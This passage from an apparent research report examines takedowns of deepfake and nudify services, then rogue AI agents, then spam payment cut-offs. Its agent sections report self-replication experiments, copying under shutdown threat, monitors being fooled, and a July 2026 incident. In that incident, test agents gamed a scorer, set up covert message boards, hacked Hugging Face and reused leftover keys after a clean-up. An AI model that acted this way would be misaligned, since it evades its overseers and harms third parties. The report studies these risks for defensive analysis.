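*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain. A developer releases an open-weight image or video model. Other people adapt it, often with a LoRA, a small add-on file that can be trained on a few photographs of a person so that a general model reproduces their likeness. Sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute the models and add-ons. Operators build them into "nudify" apps and sites, which generate a fake nude of the person in an uploaded photo, so customers need no technical skill. The images then spread on social media and forums.

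Pornographic use of open video models is concentrated in a few model families. In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai for ten popular families. Two of them, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the hits in pornographic Reddit forums but only 40% in ordinary ones. On Civitai, Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the pornographic videos, but also for 91% of the others, so its share there mostly reflects its general popularity. The searches counted all pornographic content, including fictional and consensual material, because nobody can search for non-consensual images alone.

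Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' choices affect which models people misuse. Their best evidence comes from three generations of Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion. The table shows the number of adapted versions of each on Civitai.

| Version | Release | Adult images filtered from the training data | Versions tagged as adult | Adult versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
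| 1.x | August to October 2022 | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | From November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

The filter seems to have made 2.x much less useful for abuse, but the ratios also imply only about 930 other versions of 2.x, compared with roughly 76,000 of 1.x. People therefore avoided 2.x for almost everything, partly because it was bad at adult content and at depicting celebrities. Those who wanted such images could still download 1.x, and SDXL arrived eight months later. Filtering would probably have achieved more if it had been applied to the first release.

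### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users had already begun to archive them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a Discord channel with hundreds of members who copied the models to Hugging Face, some with software that uploaded them in batches. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate search site to find them. 404 Media looked up the deleted models on that site and found more than 5,000 of them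 on Hugging Face.

About 10% of the deleted models had therefore reappeared within roughly two months. The share may be higher, since people could also have posted copies elsewhere. But 404 Media counted only re-uploads, not how often people downloaded them or used them to make images. Those 5,000 models could account for most of the earlier use if the archivists saved the most popular ones first, or very little if few people found the search site. Civitai had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in late 2024, and most of them presumably never joined the Discord channel.

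A small group of heavy users were probably the most likely to follow the models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted with a reward before the ban. Of these, 323 were for deepfakes of real people, and a few users made a larger share of the deepfake requests than of the others.

Hugging Face responded slowly. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared in July 2025, the company removed some of the models the reporters had sent it but did not ban the most active uploaders. About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many similar tools remained. Most of the uploaders from the first investigation still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of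 their content. One model in the first investigation had been on the site for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so not everything the reporters found had moved there because of the ban.

Even a complete removal of these models would have missed much of the demand. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) ran decoy image-editing applications on Hugging Face for a week. The decoys recorded each request and returned an error instead of an image. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Only 3.6% of requests concerned a recognisable person, whereas the archived Civitai models mostly depict female celebrities. Someone who wants to undress a classmate needs a general image editor rather than a model of a celebrity. However, Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the uploaded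 pictures showed real people.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, a leading site for sharing and commissioning sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. According to a homepage notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a critical service provider had permanently cut the site off, the site had lost data, and it would not relaunch. The site had started a week after Reddit banned the r/deepfakes forum, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many of the forum's members moved there.

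In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for a similar move to 4chan and two other, unnamed sites. A week before MrDeepFakes closed, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The study therefore treats the law and the closure as one event.

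For each deepfake section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section's activity before the event. They measured how far the section's activity diverged from the control's over the next 23 weeks.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
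| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| Site B, fakes | 17, not significant | No reliable estimate |
| Site B, celebrities | −65, not significant | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, since users are anonymous |

These results show no sign that the law and the closure together deterred people on the three sites. The evidence that activity moved there from MrDeepFakes is weaker. The increase on Site A began in mid-March, weeks before either event. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its figures harder to interpret. AI image tools were also improving and spreading, which could have increased posting in the AI sections without affecting the sections used for comparison.

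Former MrDeepFakes contributors probably account for only part of Site A's growth. Site A gained about 2,560 extra contributors over 23 weeks, while an earlier study found only 1,880 people who had posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Site A's total counts people again if they return after two months of inactivity. The later study also counted posts rather than views, so it can't show whether MrDeepFakes' audience found another site or whether fewer people saw the images.

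### Nudify apps and sites

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. By February 2026, two defendants had settled and 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California", the city attorney told Mantzarlis (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). A site that only blocks Californians can still serve people elsewhere, as well as people in California who hide their location.

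App stores have also acted against nudify apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, still found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same search terms no longer returned them (*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). ISD did not measure what the apps' users did next.

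Advertisers apparently expect some users of closed tools to look for a replacement. Separate research by ISD found that adverts for nudify tools often used the names of popular tools that had closed, to attract people searching for them. This is a direct sign of displacement, though it doesn't show how many people moved. Operators also keep spare web addresses. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to websites with the same format.

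Nudify services remain easy to find despite enforcement. ISD counted 181 nudify sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. Some charged as little as $1 an image, and most offered a few images free. In September 2023, the research company Graphika had counted 24 million visitors to 34 services, but the two lists differ too much to calculate a growth rate. An EU ban on such tools was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

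### Restrictions on Grok's image tool

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed Grok's images over 24 hours and found that it posted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Fortune (2026). Five leading deepfake sites averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

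On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the tool on X to paying users but left it free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the restrictions as a response to a global backlash.

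The share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Most of the fall probably came before the second set of restrictions, so the paywall or earlier unannounced changes may explain much of it.

Requests fell too. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts from November to 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance. Most were posted from late December to 11 January, while February had about 33,000 and March 15,000. Some of this decline would probably have happened without restrictions, because requests had peaked along with media attention.

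Grok was still producing such images, although ISD thought it seemed to have stopped. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used a model and human reviewers to check about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of them, Grok produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

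The restrictions on X also left people other ways to make explicit images. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity. Patane saw X users ask Grok which app was best for undressing people, and Grok replied with links to nudify services. Neither source shows how many people switched. ISD's visitor figures are averages for December to March, so they don't show whether nudify sites gained visitors when X tightened its rules.

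### Does removal matter once the weights are public?

Downloaded copies of a model remain usable after a ban like Civitai's. Kamachee and colleagues describe a related objection, the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that if one capable model is already public, another company's precautions achieve little. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) provides good evidence that such models matter. It examined 24,105 AI-made explicit images and videos from 4chan's request board over 41 days and found that open models had produced most of them.

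Kamachee and colleagues reply that many offenders have little skill and a substantial fraction are teenagers, so even modest obstacles will stop some of them. As a comparison, they cite research on online piracy in which removing pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. But they don't give a figure for the share of offenders who are minors. The comparison is also loose, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative and must either keep looking or give up.

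The 4chan study supports the reply more directly. Models and tutorials were freely available, yet people still asked strangers to make images for them. Only 22.6% of requests received a response, and a small group of providers was especially active. Many requesters presumably could not or would not run a model themselves, although some may have wanted an audience as well as an image. If the few active providers stopped, those users would lose their source of images even though the model weights remained public.

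Grok's surge also suggests that easy access leads to abuse that would not otherwise happen. Nudify sites were already cheap and popular, but users had to find a site, upload a photo and post the result elsewhere. On X, they could replace all those steps with a single public reply. If everyone inclined to make such images had already been using other tools, Grok should have added little. Oh's comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because nudify sites deliver many images privately and some of Grok's images were only suggestive. Even so, many people who used Grok on impulse probably did not move to a nudify site, much as most members of banned subreddits did not follow their community elsewhere.

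The objection is therefore right about skilled users and nudify operators, who already have the models and can rebuild. It is much less convincing for casual users, who depend on someone else to run a model for them. Removing model files does little to protect potential victims as long as a nudify site will make the same kind of image for $1. Restricting an easy-to-use service should protect them more, if the next one is noticeably harder to find or use.

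Precautions still matter for unreleased models. Old weights remain available but don't improve, so a well-filtered new video model would deny abusers some of the benefit of later progress. People can retrain a filtered model to produce sexual images, but this takes data and skill. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten developers of open video models, and none reported testing how easily someone could retrain their models this way.

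## Experiments and incidents with rogue agents

The displacement described so far depended on people deciding to carry on and finding a new provider. In a rogue deployment, the agents might do this themselves. Fear of arrest, boredom and the trouble of learning a new tool keep many people from switching, but none of these clearly applies to software. But an agent can act only while some machine is running its model, so the deployment ends if every such machine stops.

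### What agents would need to outlast a shutdown

A group of agents would need a model, computing power, money and some way to avoid notice.

The model is the hardest part of a rogue agent to replace. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that an agent built on a closed model stops, along with all its copies, when the developer switches off the server. To keep running, the agents would need a copy of the weights or another model to switch to.

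Rogue agents have to rent or hack servers to get computing power. Renting takes money and usually an account in somebody's name. Hacking avoids the expense, but the servers' owner may notice that expensive processors are busy. Both get harder as the number of copies grows. Ten copies could hide on a few servers, while 10,000 would need a lot of hardware that somebody else is paying for or watching.

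### Experiments on self-replication

In these experiments, self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The early tests made this fairly easy or examined only parts of it. RepliBench, from 2025, split self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But a model passed a task if any of ten tries succeeded, so one that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would pass about 52% of the time. RepliBench also never required a model to complete all the steps in a row.

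Pan and colleagues tested the whole process by asking 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a device that the systems could already access, without telling them how. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of attempts for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

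Air and colleagues removed the free access. They told each agent to break into a server, obtain login details, and install both a model and the program that turns it into an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

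| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |

Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the rates are probably higher now. The gap between the two columns comes from refusals. Refusals are a weak safeguard in open-weight models because people can retrain a model to stop refusing.

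Some of the copies then attacked another server. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. With one attempt at each server, it would succeed against all three about once in 1,000 tries, although a copy that fails can try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one prompt at the start and ended the experiment after the third copy.

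The test servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each ran a web application with one deliberate weakness and no defences. They also had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few ordinary web servers have, so an agent that hacked servers at random would mostly find machines it couldn't use. And the copies did not have to earn money or hide from anyone. The experiment is good evidence that models can carry out the technical steps, but not that a population of copies could keep growing.

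In some runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Removing a model from a sharing site would prevent such downloads, but an agent could still copy the weights from its own machine.

### Copying under threat of termination

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that can copy themselves do so without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster of servers. The agents had to keep the service working when demand rose or when they faced termination, and they could start more copies of themselves to do so. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start more copies than the task required. In the test with rising demand, Qwen2.5-72B started too many copies in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none,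 though both always completed the task.

This is self-replication in a loose sense, because the agents had permission to manage the cluster. Starting a few unnecessary copies is closer to wasting an employer's money than to escaping.

The study's evidence on threats is mixed. In one variation, the researchers added a shutdown threat to the rising-demand task for four models.

| Model | Trials with too many copies, no threat | Trials with too many copies, shutdown threat |
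|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 70% |

None of the four models made excess copies more often under threat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. With only ten trials per model, only the larger differences are informative. Qwen3-32B also scored above 0.7 on the study's 0-to-1 risk scale in the separate scenario about termination. The effect of a threat probably depends on whether copying looks like a way to avoid the shutdown or a reason for it.

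Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system, while working on something else, came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions to do so. Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after researchers told them they would be replaced. These cases show that the behaviour is possible under some conditions, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

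### Stopping an agent from outside

A website under attack can usually control only what the agent reads, not the agent's model or the server that runs it. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could make a harmful agent stop. They used five models, 550 harmful prompts and 250 harmless tasks. They tried four kinds of message, including a warning that cited computer-crime laws and a text that software had refined by trial and error.

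Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the message, so the main measure leaves them out:

halt rate = share that stop on reading the message / (1 − share that refuse earlier)

If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and another 40 stop when they read the message, the halt rate is 40/80, or 50%.

The messages stopped some agents, but success depended heavily on the model. All four messages also stopped harmless agents, so a site that used one would turn away lawful customers' software too. Lee and colleagues placed the message where every agent that had not already refused would read it. In real use, an agent might skip the page or cut the text, so their results are an upper limit. An operator can also tell an agent in advance to ignore such messages, a case the study included.

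Even a successful halt ends only one run. The person or program that started the agent can restart it or send it to a site without the message, so the halt protects a particular website more than it reduces total harm.

### The rogue replication threat model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out the rogue replication threat model in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. If these agents can obtain enough computing power to run more copies of themselves, and the copies can do the same, the group may grow faster than anyone can remove it. Air and colleagues point out that no single provider could contain such a group, because every copy would have to stop.

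Self-replication could start with a person who releases the agents on purpose, or with agents that begin copying themselves unprompted. The experiments are more relevant to the first case, because the researchers mostly told the agents to replicate. But a criminal with a downloaded model can already start as many copies as they can pay for. Self-replication would add the most if the agents could find computing power that the criminal couldn't obtain, or keep operating after the criminal's arrest.

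Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a threshold for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. Both companies now give priority to other dangers, but these changes don't show that either has found a flaw in the threat model for replication.

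METR's own later work gives stronger grounds for doubt. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were notably weak at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do. METR also knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

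In one exercise, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the way they can read much of a model's reasoning. Agents running on a hacked server elsewhere would not be monitored this way.

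METR's conclusions therefore apply best inside a company that owns the hardware and can search all of it. The evidence is also limited because the companies could withdraw without explanation or redact non-public information, and because METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so a finding from March 2026 may not hold in December.

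### How quickly a population could recover

A simple equation shows what a partial shutdown would achieve if agents could replicate steadily. Let N be the number of copies, r the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and k the rate at which defenders remove them. Then:

dN/dt = (r − k)N

The population grows exponentially if r is larger than k and shrinks if k is larger. A population that doubles every week has an r of about 0.099 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 7).

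Suppose 10,000 copies are spread evenly over five providers, and one provider removes all 2,000 of its copies. If nobody takes further action, the remaining 8,000 copies need to grow by a quarter to make up the loss. In general, if the population doubles every 7 days and defenders remove a share f at once, it returns to its old size in 7 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) days.

| One-time removal | Copies left | Days to return to 10,000 |
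|---|---|---|
| All copies at one provider | 8,000 | 2.3 |
| All copies at two providers | 6,000 | 5.2 |
| All copies at four providers | 2,000 | 16 |
| 90% of copies at all five | 1,000 | 23 |
| 99% of copies at all five | 100 | 47 |

An imperfect search at all five providers thus achieves more than a perfect one at four. Even 99% buys less than seven weeks.

The removal still made a difference after the population recovered. Without it, the population would have reached 12,500 by the time the survivors had grown back to 10,000. As long as growth stays exponential, the population remains a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been. In the formula for harm removed, s is 0.8, and harm falls by 20% if each copy does as much harm as before. But the population still doubles every week, so growth soon outweighs this reduction.

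The population dies out only if the removal rate k stays above the growth rate r. In this example, defenders would have to remove a little under 10% of all copies every day to hold the number steady. If they removed copies at twice the growth rate, the population would halve each week and fall from 10,000 to one in about 13 weeks. Repeated sweeps can also work if they are frequent enough. If each sweep removes 90% of copies and sweeps are three weeks apart, the population grows eightfold between sweeps and ends each cycle 20% smaller. At four weeks apart, it grows sixteenfold and ends each cycle 60% larger.

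Nobody has shown that agents can grow steadily in number outside a laboratory, let alone double every week. If each copy needed a server that costs $2,000 a month, 10,000 copies would cost $20 million a month, and four more doublings would raise that to $320 million. Agents could avoid this cost by hacking servers, but suitable ones are scarce and the easiest targets would run out. Growth would probably slow long before the equation predicts.

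The removal rate is just as uncertain. It could rise as defenders learn to recognise the copies, or fall because the copies that survive the first sweep are the best hidden. Botnets are only a partial precedent because people rebuilt them. The equation also assumes that copies at one provider survive when another provider acts. If all the copies depend on a closed model that still runs on its developer's servers, the developer can remove all 10,000 at once, whatever the value of r.

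### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents acting outside their developer's control, but it did not involve self-replication. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the test's targets could not be exploited in the way the rules required. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service.

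Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the roughly 1,200 agents on this message board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application at a cloud company and a storage account belonging to a user of another service.

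OpenAI's test runs started every agent, and the agents did not multiply by copying themselves. The number of agents on the message board jumped when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. The agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that carried out commands, but the models choosing those commands still ran at OpenAI.

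The agents also did not seem mainly concerned with their own survival. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or crash, because the results might help the others cheat. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts, so their account of the rogue agents' reasoning is less certain than their account of the broad sequence of events. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, did much of this reading.

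### How the activity survived a clean-up

Earlier agents had built a message board in May and used it again in late June. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the board, but the on-call team decided it didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages, and soon afterwards they found a new way to reach the internet.

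This is displacement by a change of method, and it took about a day. No agent needed to survive the clean-up, because OpenAI started new ones, some of them on a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use. That training may have taught the model to look for other agents, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. So even stopping every agent would not have been enough while their keys still worked.

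Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials while it still didn't know the source of the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). However, these defences probably don't explain the whole decline in activity. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents trick the scorer. Something similar to discouragement may therefore have occurred, though the agents might have continued if OpenAI had let them run longer.

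### Tracing agents across companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence but did not connect it until 20 July.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
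| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | The companies match their evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account.

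If Hugging Face had sent the server name to the main AI companies on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it and identified the source that day. OpenAI had similarly linked the A2Z influence operation to one of its own earlier bans, using details that Anthropic had published. But companies can share such details only after someone has found them, and Hugging Face first had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial AI models slowed this work by blocking its requests, because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards.

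OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all known uses of the main model's family by 23 July. It then found another version in light use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI had full control of the weights and the servers, yet it needed nine days to find every running version. Perez notes that Hugging Face relied on its own defences to stop the hacking, rather than on any law about AI, which worked because the company needed to control only its own machines.

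*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from open environments, where many of the necessary controls are beyond any one organisation's reach. The July agents moved from a governed system into an open environment, but their models stayed in the governed system, where OpenAI could turn them off. Before the match, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. If it had been an open-weight model on hacked servers, no model company would have had records to compare, and investigators would have had to find the machines one host at a time.

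## Comparing the points at which one can intervene

A deployment depends on accounts, keys, servers, payments and people, and someone who wants to shut it down can intervene at any of these points. A good intervention point is hard to substitute and expensive or slow to replace. Whoever controls it is also within reach of the law or willing to act voluntarily, and cutting it off does little harm to lawful users.

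The cost of replacement includes the income an offender loses in the meantime. If a replacement costs R and takes T days to arrange, and the offender normally earns L a day, then:

cost of the cut = R + L × T

Suppose a website selling counterfeit pills earns $1,000 a day. Losing a web address that takes an hour and $1 to replace would cost it about $43. Losing the bank account that receives its card payments would cost it $14,000 plus fees if opening another took two weeks. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone can make the bank act, or how many honest shops would suffer if it did.

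### Banks, hosts and registrars in the spam trade

In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues compared several intervention points in the spam trade. They followed spam for pills, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the link in the e-mail to the bank that collected the money. To find the banks, they attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and banks authorised 76 of them. They then estimated how much of the trade would stop, at least briefly, if a particular bank, web host or registrar (a company that sells web addresses) cut off its customers.

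| Target | Share of the largest supplier | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Almost 40% of advertised web addresses | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 an address in bulk |
| Web host | Just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosting companies, and millions of hacked computers | New servers on demand, at low cost |
| Bank | Over 60% of payments | Few banks that knowingly accept such sellers | Days or weeks, plus setup fees |

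Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in spam. Registrars were fairly concentrated too, but spammers could easily buy domain names from another one. Liu and colleagues found that spammers had quickly worked around earlier crackdowns by registrars. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a target, unless its customers would struggle to replace it.

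Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months. Many sellers still used the same banks, and most of those that switched moved to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This suggests that few banks would take such customers. But nobody had cut off all the known banks at once, so the study could not show how sellers would respond to that.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) expressed doubt that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much of their spam did not sell goods directly. But it reported that DnB Nord, the parent company of a Latvian bank named in the research, had already confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer concerned.

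Persuading banks one at a time would be slow, and the sales might be legal where the banks were based. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks, which issued many of the buyers' cards, could instead refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases would be enough to update the blacklist, while a seller would need days or weeks to find another bank. The defender could therefore identify each replacement faster than the seller could arrange it, which was not the case in most of the takedowns described earlier.

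### How sellers adapted

Payment cut-offs moved from proposal to practice within a few years. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, starts from the observation that spam for pills or fake software makes economic sense only if customers can pay. Google (2015) listed disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes.

The usual method was to buy something from the site, see which merchant account received the money, and complain to Visa or Mastercard. Sellers of counterfeit goods responded by hiring "bullet-proof" card-processing services. By 2016, these services had become essential to the sellers' profits, according to the summary of a talk published by the computing association USENIX (2016). Some of the trade therefore survived by moving to specialist payment firms, just as other criminals had moved to bulletproof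 hosts, but the sellers now had another supplier to pay.

Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied an attempt to undermine the payment system used by booters and concluded that this kind of intervention can limit what operators can do and make accepting payments riskier. Operators can respond by switching to other forms of payment. For example, the bulletproof host MaxiDed accepted more cryptocurrencies as PayPal became harder to use.

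Cryptocurrency has weakened payment cut-offs more for some kinds of crime than for others. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) studied sextortion spam, which threatens to expose people's sexual behaviour unless they pay in Bitcoin. It notes that traditional spammers needed credible websites, reliable payment services and a bank willing to take the money. Sextortionists need none of these because victims send them the coins directly. A business that sells to the public finds it harder to rely on cryptocurrency, since many customers prefer to pay by card. Criminals who want ordinary money must also exchange their coins, often through a company that police can approach.

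*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) still regards collecting money as the hardest part of online abuse to expand, because channels for cashing out are scarce and subject to identity checks, while accounts, traffic and servers are cheap and plentiful. The paper suggests looking for many fake accounts that send money to the same place. A fraud group might have 50 chatbot accounts but only three bank accounts to receive victims' money, so closing the bank accounts should hurt it more.

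### Applying the test to AI

A company can easily close accounts, but the people using them can soon get new ones. Google made its own accounts 30 to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying how sellers registered them in bulk. In another project, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and used them to help Twitter recognise others. Immediately after Twitter acted, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, only 50% did, and prices had not changed. A 40% increase on a $5 account adds $2, which would hardly matter to a romance fraud group unless it needed thousands of accounts.

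People who resell AI access get it in many ways, so stopping one would leave the others. *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, from the Chinese outlet Tech星球, describes relays that pool free credits meant for start-ups, split one subscription among 20 people, or use access taken from a large employer. 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026) describes firms that register as makers of short video dramas in places that subsidise computing, get bulk discounts from cloud companies, and resell some of the access.

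Revoking a key rarely harms bystanders, and it can make resold access less reliable even if the reseller has spare keys. According to 元变量, sellers sometimes give the same key to several customers, who then run into usage limits or sudden bans. Revocation works against rogue agents only if defenders find every key, as OpenAI learned when agents reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind.

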